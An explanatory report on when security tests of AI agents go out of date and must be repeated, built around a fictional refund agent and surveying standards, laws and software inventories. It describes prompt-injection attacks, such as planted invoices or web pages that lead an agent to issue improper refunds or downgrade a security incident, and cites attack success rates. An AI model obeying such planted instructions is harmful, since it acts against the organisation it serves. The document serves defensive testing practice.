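# Repeating security tests of AI systems when threats, suppliers or dependencies change

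## What a security test of an AI system shows and how it goes out of date

A security test is an attempt to find out how someone could make a computer system do harm, for instance by leaking data or paying out money it should not. Organisations have tested ordinary software this way for decades and now test AI systems too, especially agents, in which a language model reads material, decides what to do next and acts through software tools. The test takes a few days or weeks and covers whatever version of the system is running, but people then rely on the result for months. During those months, a supplier may alter a component or attackers may learn a new technique, even if the team that built the system changes nothing. Security teams therefore need a way to tell when an old result no longer holds and which tests to repeat.

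### A configured system

A fictional company runs an AI customer-support agent. When a customer writes in about a broken kettle, the agent looks up the returns policy, replies, and can issue a refund. The model belongs to an outside provider, which runs it on its own servers. Requests reach the model through a gateway, an open-source program the company installed to route and log model traffic. A document store holds the company's policies and the files that customers upload. A refund tool sends payment requests to the company's payment service, which rejects any refund above $200 unless a member of staff has approved it. That check runs on the company's server and does not depend on what the model writes.

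*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for tying test evidence to deployment decisions, calls this kind of arrangement a "configured system", meaning a model together with the prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, software and safeguards it runs with. The term is useful because the harm a model can do depends largely on what it runs with. The same model could lose the company a great deal of money if it had the refund tool without the $200 check, but could lose none through refunds if it ran in a chat window without the tool.

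### What the main kinds of test can find

The cheapest test is a vulnerability scan, in which a program identifies the software on a machine and compares it with a database of known flaws. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that scans quickly find outdated versions, missing patches and misconfigurations. It also warns that they raise many false alarms, miss weaknesses that appear only when several small flaws combine, and depend on how recently someone updated the database. A scan of the refund agent might find a published flaw in the gateway, but it would not test how the model treats a dishonest customer.

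In a penetration test, people attack the system as a real intruder would, usually by chaining weaknesses together. A tester might use the gateway flaw to get onto the machine, then find the key to the model provider's account there. According to NIST, such a test can also show how skilled an attacker would need to be and whether the defenders notice. Penetration testing takes a lot of expert labour and can damage the system.

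In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service agents, separates direct injection, where the attacker types the text into the conversation, from indirect injection, where the text sits in outside content that the model reads later. For the refund agent, that content could be an uploaded repair invoice. Testers plant many such texts and count how often the attack works to get an attack success rate.

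Attack success rates vary widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The organisers showed attackers more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker would normally see, so the figures are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

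The choice of attacks matters as much as the number. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which planted content makes a claim about something its source has no authority to decide. In one, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 although the platform's order record authorises $899.99. The researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied the justification. One version demanded the larger sum without giving a reason, another cited a false refund policy, and another asserted that the larger sum was the authorised total. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of plain demands to 2.4%, but false statements about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A company that tested its agent only with plain demands would have missed the higher rate.

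A red-team exercise is broader. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* describes it as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A red team working on the refund agent might phone the staff who approve large refunds, which no scan and few injection tests would cover. People in AI use the term "red teaming" more loosely. *AI Red Teaming*, a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency post by Spring and Bawa, applies it to any third-party safety and security evaluation of an AI system, and treats it as one part of ordinary software testing. A report that mentions "red teaming" may describe almost any of the work above, so its reader has to check which.

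### Compromised resources and violated objectives

Penetration testers have traditionally looked for compromised resources, such as an account taken over or a database read. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) keeps that criterion and also counts an attack as successful if it induces behaviour that violates one of the system's operational objectives, along a path that is feasible under a stated threat model. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system must preserve even under attack, and a threat model sets out what the attacker can reach and do. Under this definition, a tester who fails to get into a company's servers or steal any passwords can still succeed by uploading an invoice that causes the company's AI agent to refund a purchase nobody made.

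Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of an assistant in a security operations centre. An attacker with no access to the centre plants text on a web page. The assistant reads the page while investigating an alert, then downgrades a serious incident that a human analyst should have seen. The attack succeeds without compromising any server. Under the definition, a model error counts as a security finding only if the tester shows that an adversary caused it and could do so in practice. Because models behave variably, Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want the report to give the number of trials, the success rate, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool permissions.

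The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. The best support for it comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested a defence that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what values. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with the defence and 17.0% with no defence. The defence made little difference because the agent was using a tool it was supposed to use and only the amount was wrong, so a tester looking for unauthorised access would have found none.

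Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write the objectives down, and that doing so is partly a value judgement. "No refund above $200 without approval" is easy to test, but it would miss an improper refund on a $40 kettle. "No refund that the policy does not allow" would cover that case, but testers then need somebody to rule on disputed refunds. The wider definition also makes results go out of date sooner. Whether an intruder can reach a server depends mostly on software and network settings, while whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund also depends on the model version, the prompt and whatever is in the document store that day.

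### Why a result lapses when the team has changed nothing

The central argument for retesting after outside events is short.

1. A test result holds for one configuration, one set of attacks and one environment.
2. Each of these can change without a decision by the team that designs and tests the system.
3. A team that retests only after its own design changes will therefore miss some of the events that make a result false.

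As Allahbakhsh and colleagues put it, testers who find no penetration have established only that the scenarios they tried did not produce one. Statistics do not remove this limit. Srivastava gives the example of an invented refund agent in which none of 60 forced attempts completes an over-limit refund. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate then runs from zero to 6.0%. More trials narrow it. With n clean trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so a team needs 299 trials to get below 1% and 2,995 to get below 0.1%. But the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate, and it accounts only for sampling error. If an administrator rewrites the payment service's approval rule a week later, those 2,995 trials will have tested a rule that is no longer in use.

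The configuration can easily change without a decision by the organisation that runs the system. The provider can update the model, and the people who maintain the gateway can release a new version that installs itself. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) add that a tool can silently change the meaning of what it returns. They call the result "evidence decay", meaning that a claim made at release goes out of date even though the system has never failed a release test. The environment can also change without anyone noticing. If the sales department starts letting outside traders upload documents, strangers can write text that the agent will read.

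The set of attacks changes even when every component stays the same. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks, designed against the specific defence under test, easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Ordinary software scans also go out of date, though the problem is milder. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) compares tools that look for known flaws in software packages. Repeating its reference data collection after a short interval, with the same parameters, produced small but visible shifts in what the tools appeared to find, because the vulnerability databases behind them had changed.

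Rules that tie security testing to design changes are common. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the government of New South Wales, calls for a penetration test around launch, after any significant change, with major new features and, for public systems, with configuration changes. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* calls for regular assessment, especially during major changes to the codebase. Digital NSW also requires vulnerability assessments whether or not the service has changed, because secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. For the refund agent, these assessments would probably reveal the gateway flaw. They would not help with an unannounced model update, which no vulnerability database lists. Even if "any significant change" includes a supplier's changes, a team will not act on a change it has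 not heard of.

Automated checks in the team's own release process have the same gap, because a provider's update to a hosted model may not pass through that process. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend rerunning attack scenarios before new prompts, models, permissions or retrieval settings go live, which seems right for changes that do pass through it.

The argument's conclusion applies only to "some" events, without specifying how many or how much each one matters. A change to the refund tool does not necessarily affect the results of a gateway scan, so teams need records of what each result depends on. There is little research on this question. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, against 105 about behaviour, though they counted papers and did not judge their quality. The problem also predates AI agents. *SoK*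 (2026), a study of the Common Criteria scheme for certifying the security of IT products, describes months-long evaluations that certify a build the vendor has long since replaced.

### What counts as an external change

An external change is a security-relevant change that the team designing and testing the system did not make. An internal design change is one that this team decides on and makes. The distinction matters because the team knows about its own changes and can attach a test to each, but it learns of an external change only if somebody is watching for it.

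Some changes are hard to classify as internal or external. Suppose the team turns on automatic updates for the gateway, and a new version later installs itself. Turning on automatic updates was an internal design change. The new version is an external change, because the gateway's maintainers wrote it and chose its timing, and nobody on the team reviewed it before it went live. If an engineer on the team had read and approved the same update, it would have been an internal change, because someone who knew about the security tests would have had a chance to consider how the update might affect them.

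Suppose an administrator in the finance department raises the limit in the payment service from $200 to $2,000. This change is external even though the administrator works for the same company, because "external" here means outside the team. Changes made by colleagues are arguably easier to overlook than a supplier's, because no security bulletin announces them.

The hardest case is a new attack on a system that has not changed. The agent was just as weak on the day of the test, although the testers did not know it. The record of the test is still accurate, since those 60 attempts did fail. But people concluded from it that the agent withstands the attacks it is likely to meet, and that conclusion no longer holds. A security claim depends partly on what attackers know, so a change in their knowledge counts as an external change. So does a newly published flaw in an old version of the gateway.

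### Retests, monitoring, patches and annual tests

A retest repeats all or part of an earlier security test, adding new attacks if the event that prompted it calls for them. Companies already do several other things that might seem to make a retest unnecessary.

Monitoring means watching the live system, for example through a daily count of refunds. It can reveal real attacks on customers' accounts, including ones no tester thought of, which a retest in a sandbox cannot do. But it detects only what has already happened. The refund count will look normal if nobody has yet tried the new kind of false invoice, and it may still look normal if somebody is using it for $40 at a time. Srivastava adds that a monitor shows whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold, but not that the safeguards work. Mirto and colleagues argue that monitoring can show a change but cannot show when earlier validation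 has lapsed, unless the team has written down beforehand which changes invalidate it.

A company that knows its gateway has a dangerous flaw should fix it without waiting for a test to confirm it, because only a fix removes the weakness. But a patch also changes the system. Srivastava writes that "every intervention is a new claim", and that claim needs its own evidence. The new gateway version might close the published flaw but also change how the gateway passes the company's instructions to the model. A retest can show whether the old attack still works in this system and whether the patch has created a new weakness.

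An annual test has the advantage of needing no trigger. A retest after an event depends on someone noticing the event, and finance may never mention that it raised the limit. A tester who comes every March will find the change anyway, but too late. If the limit goes up in April, the company relies on a false result for eleven months, so it has to set the timing of scheduled and event-driven tests together.

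## Which outside events standards and laws count as a reason to retest

Several standards, laws and certification schemes set out when an organisation must repeat its security work, but they rarely call for a repeat test after an outside event. More often, the organisation must run a scan, review its risks or notify someone, and it usually decides for itself whether the event was serious enough to require this.

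The most detailed standard for AI is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI is a European standards body, and its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37) and SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The payment card industry's security standard is PCI DSS. Its publisher, PCI SSC, gives the official interpretation of "significant change" in *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?*. AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents, whose controls appear in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

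Three EU laws also matter: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act for hardware and software products, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial firms. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice.

In ETSI's provisions, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Text | Event named | Who must act | What must follow | Binding? |
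|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, 5.4.1-2 | "major AI system updates" | Developers | New security testing ("should") | Voluntary |
| EN 304 223, 5.2.3-3 | Intending to use a released model | Developers and system operators | Rerun evaluations ("shall") | Voluntary |
| EN 304 223, 5.1.3-1.1 | A new or updated setting | Developers and system operators | Threat modelling and risk management ("shall") | Voluntary |
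| EN 304 223, 5.1.1-1 | "new substantial AI-related security threats" | Organisations | Update staff training ("shall") | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-37 | Significant changes in a system or its environment | Authorizing official | Decide whether to reauthorise | US federal agencies |
| SP 800-53, RA-3 | Significant changes to the system, its environment or other relevant conditions | The organisation | Update the risk assessment | US federal agencies |
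| SP 800-53, RA-5 | Reports of new vulnerabilities that may affect the system | The organisation | Scan | US federal agencies |
| SP 800-53, CA-8 | None (a schedule) | The organisation | Penetration test | US federal agencies, high-impact systems |
| PCI DSS | "significant change" | Organisations that handle card data | Scan and penetration test | By contract |
| AI Act, Article 43 | "substantial modification" | Providers of high-risk systems | New conformity assessment | Law, once the high-risk duties apply |
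| EU code of practice | Developments that materially undermine an earlier risk assessment | Signatories | Update the assessment and report | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Manufacturers | Notice within 24 hours | Law |
| DORA, Article 26 | None (normally every three years) | Designated financial firms | Threat-led penetration test | Law |
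| AIUC-1 | None (every three months) | Certified companies | Outside testing of tool calls | By choice |

### Updates and new settings

Provision 5.4.1-2 is the closest EN 304 223 comes to a general retesting rule. Under it, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. ETSI does not define "major". It defines a "developer" as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a "system operator" as anyone who runs one. The company with the refund agent is both, because it built the agent around another firm's model and runs the agent itself.

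In a companion guide, TR 104 128, ETSI recommends penetration testing and red teaming for any major update. In one of the guide's fictional examples, a company runs a chatbot on an outside model. When it switches to a new major version of the model, it runs automated tests to check that its guardrails still work. The example covers only a supplier's change that the company knows about and has chosen to adopt. If the provider replaces the model but keeps the same name, the company doesn't make a switch, so nothing prompts the tests.

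Provision 5.2.3-3 uses the stronger verb "shall" in requiring developers and system operators to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. This plainly applies when a company picks a model, but it is less clear whether it applies again each time the provider alters a model already in use. A cautious reader would treat the altered model as a new release, though the wording does not require this. The guide also lets the chatbot company consult other people's evaluations instead of running its own. Those might show that a model has become easier to manipulate in general, but they could not show how it would use the company's refund tool.

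Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires an organisation to carry out threat modelling whenever a new or updated setting brings security risks, whoever changed the setting. This covers a finance administrator who raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, at least if the payment service counts as part of the AI system. But threat modelling is analysis, and a team could complete it without attempting a refund.

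The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to put it through a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that plans for model updates in its first assessment can therefore make some of them without a new assessment. This is reasonable if the first assessment examined what those updates might do, but much less so if the provider merely wrote that updates would occur.

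### Changes at a supplier

PCI DSS is the clearest of these texts on suppliers. Organisations must repeat vulnerability scans and penetration tests after a significant change to their cardholder data environment, meaning the systems and people that handle card data. PCI SSC lists six kinds of change that an organisation must consider:

- new hardware, software or networking equipment in the environment
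- replacements or major upgrades of hardware and software there
- changes in how account data flows or where it is stored
- changes to the environment's boundary or to the scope of the assessment
- changes to supporting infrastructure, such as directory services, logging and monitoring
- changes to third-party providers that support the environment or meet PCI DSS requirements for the organisation, or to the services they provide

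The reference to services in the last item matters most for a hosted model, because the service can change while the provider and contract stay the same. If customers type card numbers into the chat and the agent passes them to the model provider, a model update could fall under this item. PCI DSS hardly applies to an agent that never handles card data and cannot affect the systems that do.

NIST warns that an outside provider's service may change rapidly, that the customer may have little control over it, and that the usual methods of checking it, including testing before deployment, may not be feasible. The customer then relies largely on its trust in the provider. If it doesn't trust the provider enough, NIST's options are to add compensating controls, accept more risk, find a more trustworthy provider or do without the service. The refund agent's $200 check is a compensating control because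 it limits the damage from a bad model update, whether or not anybody tests the update.

A provider's own test results can help, but NIST advises caution because their scope and rigour vary widely. ETSI recommends in EN 304 223 that developers help system operators evaluate model changes, for example by offering preview access and separate versions of the model's API. Operators could then test a new model before it reaches their customers. This is only a recommendation, so a developer can leave it out and still claim to meet the standard.

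### Newly published vulnerabilities

The standards and laws are clearest about published software flaws. Control RA-5 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to scan a system on a schedule that it sets, and also when someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect the system, even if nobody has changed the system.

The chatbot company in ETSI's guide uses automated scanning tools, and the guide suggests scanning third-party components regularly, for example daily. The company patches critical flaws within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. It also runs regression tests when it patches automatically, though their stated purpose is to avoid breaking the software.

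For the refund agent, these rules would probably lead to a scan and a patch of the gateway, but they do not require anyone to attack the patched system.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users, which may give them the information they need to start a retest, although the Act does not require one. The full duties apply to manufacturers that supply products commercially. If volunteers maintain the gateway and nobody sells it, the company may have to learn of the flaw another way.

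### New attacks on an unchanged system

Criminals might discover a new kind of false invoice that fools the refund agent even though nothing in the agent has changed. ETSI EN 304 223 lists new threats as a reason to update the AI content of staff training. It also says organisations should review their threat models regularly, but none of its provisions makes a new threat a reason to retest.

The companion guide nearly closes this gap. In one of ETSI's examples, a chatbot company learns from threat intelligence feeds that hackers have adopted new prompt injection techniques, including the use of emoticons to get past safety measures, so it builds and deploys guardrails. In another, a developer adds safety features after a new research paper describes a way around a model's safeguards. ETSI mentions no test in either example, before or after the new defence is added. A team that followed the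 examples literally would not know whether the attack worked on its system or whether the defence stopped it.

The same guide also describes a slower way to get a new threat tested. The chatbot company includes threats from its threat model, such as prompt injection through uploaded PDFs, in its annual penetration test. A refund team that did the same could add false invoices to its threat model, but they wouldn't be tested until the next annual test.

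A third document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a system meets EN 304 223. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. It concerns conformity with the existing provisions, so it could improve how organisations test but is unlikely to give them a new reason to test.

ETSI has also published a method for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, in which software repeatedly measures a system against set thresholds. When it launched the method, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time were no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing. Frequent measurement would help with an unannounced model update if the measurements included attacks, but it would help less with a new attack. Stakeholders approve the plan for what to measure at the start, and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements.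 The results of earlier assessments can feed into the plan, but they will not include a new attack that nobody has measured, so the software could rerun last year's injection tests every night without testing for it.

US federal rules give new threats more weight. Before an agency puts a system into use, a senior "authorizing official" formally accepts its risks. NIST makes this official responsible for deciding whether significant changes in the system or its environment require a new authorisation. Appendix F of its framework describes "event-driven" authorisation, in which agencies define beforehand which events will prompt a review. The suggested triggers include new information about threats or vulnerabilities, a rise in the problems that monitoring finds, and significant changes to the system or its environment. One example of a change in environment is specific and credible information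 that someone is targeting the organisation. The official can then order a complete review or one limited to what the event affects.

Control RA-3 also requires the agency to update its risk assessment after significant changes to the system or its environment, and when other conditions change in ways that may affect security. A new attack counts as such a change. Neither RA-3 nor event-driven authorisation guarantees that anyone will repeat the security tests, because an official could review the new information and accept the risk in writing instead.

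A new attack matters under the AI Act because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life, including resistance to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model fail. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and use what they learn in risk management. A provider that learned of an attack that defeated its safeguards and did nothing would struggle to show that it had met these duties, but it has to work out for itself that retesting is the way to meet them. The new attack does not count as a substantial modification, because the system itself has not changed.

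Under the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice, signatories update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. One such ground is a development that undermines the validity of their earlier evaluations. A new attack can fit that description, but the duty covers large-scale "systemic" risks from the most capable models, so it would not require the refund company's model provider to check whether a new false invoice works on one retailer's agent.

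### Tests on a fixed calendar

Some of the strictest testing rules rely on a schedule rather than an event. Control CA-8 in SP 800-53 requires penetration testing on systems the organisation chooses, at a frequency it chooses. NIST includes the control in its standard set only for high-impact systems, where a breach could do severe harm.

According to CompliancePoint, AIUC-1 requires expert third parties to evaluate an agent's tool calls at least every three months, looking for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. This suits the refund agent because its most dangerous ability is a tool call. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the scheme's owner updates the standard every quarter. The tests can therefore include new attacks even if the certified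 company has not heard of them.

A quarterly test should reveal finance's higher refund limit within about three months. That is a long time to leave a $2,000 limit unchecked, so a quarterly schedule reduces the need for event-driven tests but doesn't remove it.

Under DORA, financial firms that their supervisors designate must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the frequency. Testers attack live systems as current intelligence suggests real attackers would. Because the timing is largely set by the calendar, a technique that appears a month after a test may go untested for almost three years, unless the firm's other testing catches it. DORA also requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions every year, and to reassess risk after each major change to their infrastructure or processes.

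### What applies in December 2026

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, but it would cover the fictional company only if the company were a financial firm. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Their remaining duties, including regular security tests of their products, begin on 11 December 2027. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

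The dates for high-risk systems are less certain. Under the original AI Act, the duties for these systems would start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, wrote a guide to conformity assessment while the amendments were pending and planned to revise it after their approval. Anyone using such a guide should check which dates it uses. The refund agent probably falls outside these duties, because Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

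EN 304 223 is available now, after ETSI adopted it in December 2025. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Wired-Gov reported that the UK government plans to align its code of practice on AI cyber security with the standard. None of these steps makes the standard compulsory for the refund company, though a large customer could demand it in a contract.

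NIST's AI-specific guidance is less advanced. NIST plans a series of "overlays", which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of system, including single AI agents. The project was first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". At that point, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* included a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished overlay. NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary guide to applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and released a preliminary draft in December 2025. For now, a federal agency with a refund agent has to interpret the general controls itself.

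### Who decides what is "major" or "significant"

Nearly all the event-based rules use an adjective such as "major" or "significant" to set which events count. ETSI leaves "major" undefined. SP 800-37 defines a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, so somebody has to predict the effect before deciding whether to examine it. PCI SSC names six kinds of change and asks each organisation to determine whether a given change is significant for it.

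There are good reasons to leave this to the organisation. PCI SSC points out that significance depends heavily on how an environment is set up. A new gateway version may matter a great deal if the gateway holds the key to the model provider's account, and very little if it only counts requests. Someone writing an international standard cannot know how each organisation uses its gateway.

A strict retesting rule could also make systems less safe. ETSI's imaginary chatbot company patches its software packages every week. If each patch required a penetration test, the company would need 52 tests a year and would be tempted to patch less often. Attackers would then have more time to exploit flaws that already had fixes.

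Fixed lists also become outdated. The six kinds of change listed in PCI DSS suit a network that handles card data, and the list doesn't mention prompts or models. A broad word such as "significant" can cover kinds of change that nobody had thought of when the standard was written.

The main argument against discretion is that the person who decides often has a reason to refuse a retest. NIST notes that authorizing officials typically oversee a system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. This deliberately makes them accountable for a bad decision, but it also means they would have to pay for the retest or accept the delay if a change turned out to be significant.

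Words like "major" also encourage people to judge a change by its size. Few engineers would call raising the refund limit a major update, since it means editing one number, but it lets the agent issue refunds ten times larger without approval. A redesign of the chat window might take months and have no effect on security.

Undefined terms are also hard to enforce. If the refund company skips a retest after a model update, an auditor applying provision 5.4.1-2 would first have to show that the update was major, and even then the company would have ignored only a recommendation. Two companies could make opposite decisions about the same update and both claim to meet the standard.

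On balance, organisations should keep the final decision on whether to retest, because testing everything is costly and outsiders don't know enough to choose for them. But they should be required to consider the question. Of these texts, PCI DSS handles this best, since it requires an organisation to judge whether a change of service provider calls for a test, but allows it to conclude that none is necessary. A version for AI would also need to cover model updates, new attack methods and changes to what an agent's tools can do. The organisation would need to write down its threshold for retesting before the event, when nobody yet knows how much cost or delay a retest would involve.

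## Recording what each test result depends on

An organisation can judge whether an outside event affects a test result only if it knows what the result depended on. Suppose the refund company reads about a flaw in an open-source compression library. An inventory of the agent's software would show whether the agent includes that library. To find out which tests to repeat, the company also needs a record that links each result to the components it depended on. Widely used standards exist for the inventory, but the linking record still exists mostly in proposals.

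### The software inventory

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which updates the contents they expect. Nine of the 17 fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it and when. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers for looking it up in databases, cryptographic hash, the algorithm that produced the hash, and its relationships to other components.

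A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so a company can check that it is running the file it tested by comparing the file's current hash with the one recorded at the time of the test.

The relationships matter because most software contains other software. The gateway might use a web library that uses the compression library, which the gateway's maintainers never chose. The 2021 guidance called for only top-level components, but CISA now wants the indirect ones too. When a flaw is reported in a component, a company should then be able to search its SBOM and conclude that it is unaffected if the component isn't listed. This works only if the list is complete, so SBOM authors should mark any missing information as unknown or withheld. They should also issue a new SBOM with every release.

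An SBOM for the refund agent would list the gateway and its libraries. It could leave out the $200 refund limit, because CISA lets SBOM authors exclude files that aren't code. They may still include configuration files that affect security. CISA also acknowledges that AI systems may have components its SBOM fields do not capture.

### What the AI extensions add and leave out

Most SBOMs use either SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. Both now cover AI. CycloneDX version 1.7, defined in Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), includes machine learning models alongside software and services. SPDX 3 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets. Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes both formats as extending the inventory to models, datasets, frameworks and configurations, and their origins.

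OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* shows how this works for a model that anyone can download. The model gets an entry like any other component. Because model makers often don't number their versions as software makers do, the entry can use a commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the files in a repository. The guide also covers training data and prompt templates. It explains how to identify a particular compressed copy when a repository holds several, which is useful because test results for one copy may not hold for another.

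The voluntary list of minimum elements for AI from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) covers hashes of models and datasets, the flow of data between components and outside services, and security controls such as defences against prompt injection. The group considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided not to make it a separate element.

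Tool permissions are a more serious gap for the refund agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" and compares its fields with those of CycloneDX, which has an equivalent for a tool's name but not for its permissions to read, write or execute. An inventory's entry for the refund tool could therefore stay the same after somebody allowed the tool to pay refunds without an order number.

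A test result can also depend on how an agent's tools are described. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), these servers give the model descriptions of each tool and its parameters, which directly affect how the agent plans and which tools it calls. Somebody could therefore change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a description, without changing the tool's code.

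The next version of CycloneDX should narrow this gap. In *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, OWASP CycloneDX announced that the new version would let organisations record which tools an agent may call, where a human must approve its actions, and what the agent actually does. It planned the release for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

Live data is harder to record in any format. A hash works for a fixed dataset, but the refund agent's document store changes whenever a customer uploads an invoice. An inventory that followed the G7 list would show that documents flow from the store to the model, but not necessarily what the store held on the day of the test or who could add to it.

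The formats also do little to connect an inventory to security tests. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own proposed fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, and found that neither explicitly provides for security evidence such as the output of probes run against a model. The G7 list has an element for security metrics, but a score entered there would not show which components the score depends on.

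### Configuration pins

A configuration pin records the exact version or hash of a tested component. The company updates its inventory as the system changes but keeps the pins as they were on the day of the test. Comparing the two shows what has changed since.

The refund company might store these pins with the result of an injection test. All the values are invented.

| Component | What the team recorded on the day of the test |
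|---|---|
| Gateway | Version 4.2.1; hash begins 9f3c71 |
| Model | The provider's name for the model and its release date; hash unknown |
| Company's instructions to the model | Hash begins 05be2a |
| Refund tool | Version 1.3; hash of its description and parameters begins c8410d; may create refunds but not edit orders |
| Payment service | Staff approval needed above $200 |
| Company policies | Hash of the policy folder begins 77a9e0 |
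| Customer uploads | Contents not pinned; only logged-in customers can upload |

Comparing the payment service entry with the live setting would have revealed the change in the finance department, even if nobody had told the security team. When an administrator raises the limit to $2,000, the live setting no longer matches the recorded one. Preferably, a program would make this comparison every day.

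For customer uploads, the team recorded who can add documents, because the documents change too quickly to record specific versions. If the sales department later lets outside traders upload files, that entry will no longer be accurate.

The model entry is weaker than the others because the company cannot compute a hash of a file that only the provider holds. Koch's inventory of the AI components behind a piece of engineering work labels the level of confidence in each entry as declared, inferred, verified or unresolved. Under this scheme, the gateway's hash would count as verified because the company computed it, while the model's name would count only as declared by the provider.

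### The Evidence Validity Register

Pins show that something has changed, but not which results the change affects. R-BED, the November 2026 proposal, addresses this gap with an Evidence Validity Register. For every test result, the team records the claim it supports, the pins, the test conditions, the date, an owner and a review date. The team also lists the components the result depends on and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral.

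When a component changes, someone classifies the change as patch, minor or major. The team then uses Srivastava's default table to look up how the change affects each test result. Organisations may make the table stricter.

| Size of change | Peripheral dependency | Relevant dependency | Critical dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Minor | No effect | Review | Retest |
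| Major | Review | Retest | Invalid |

The four effects mean the following:

- **No effect:** the team records the change and keeps using the result.
- **Review:** a person confirms that the result still holds.
- **Retest:** the team cannot use the result for new decisions until it has rerun the test. The result can support the existing permission to operate, but only until a stated deadline.
- **Invalid:** the result no longer supports the claim, which goes back to being unresolved.

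When a result is marked "retest" or "invalid", whoever authorised the system must review the authorisation if it relied on that result. The register only shows that a decision is needed. The refund company could switch off automatic refunds until it has a new result, or have staff approve each one.

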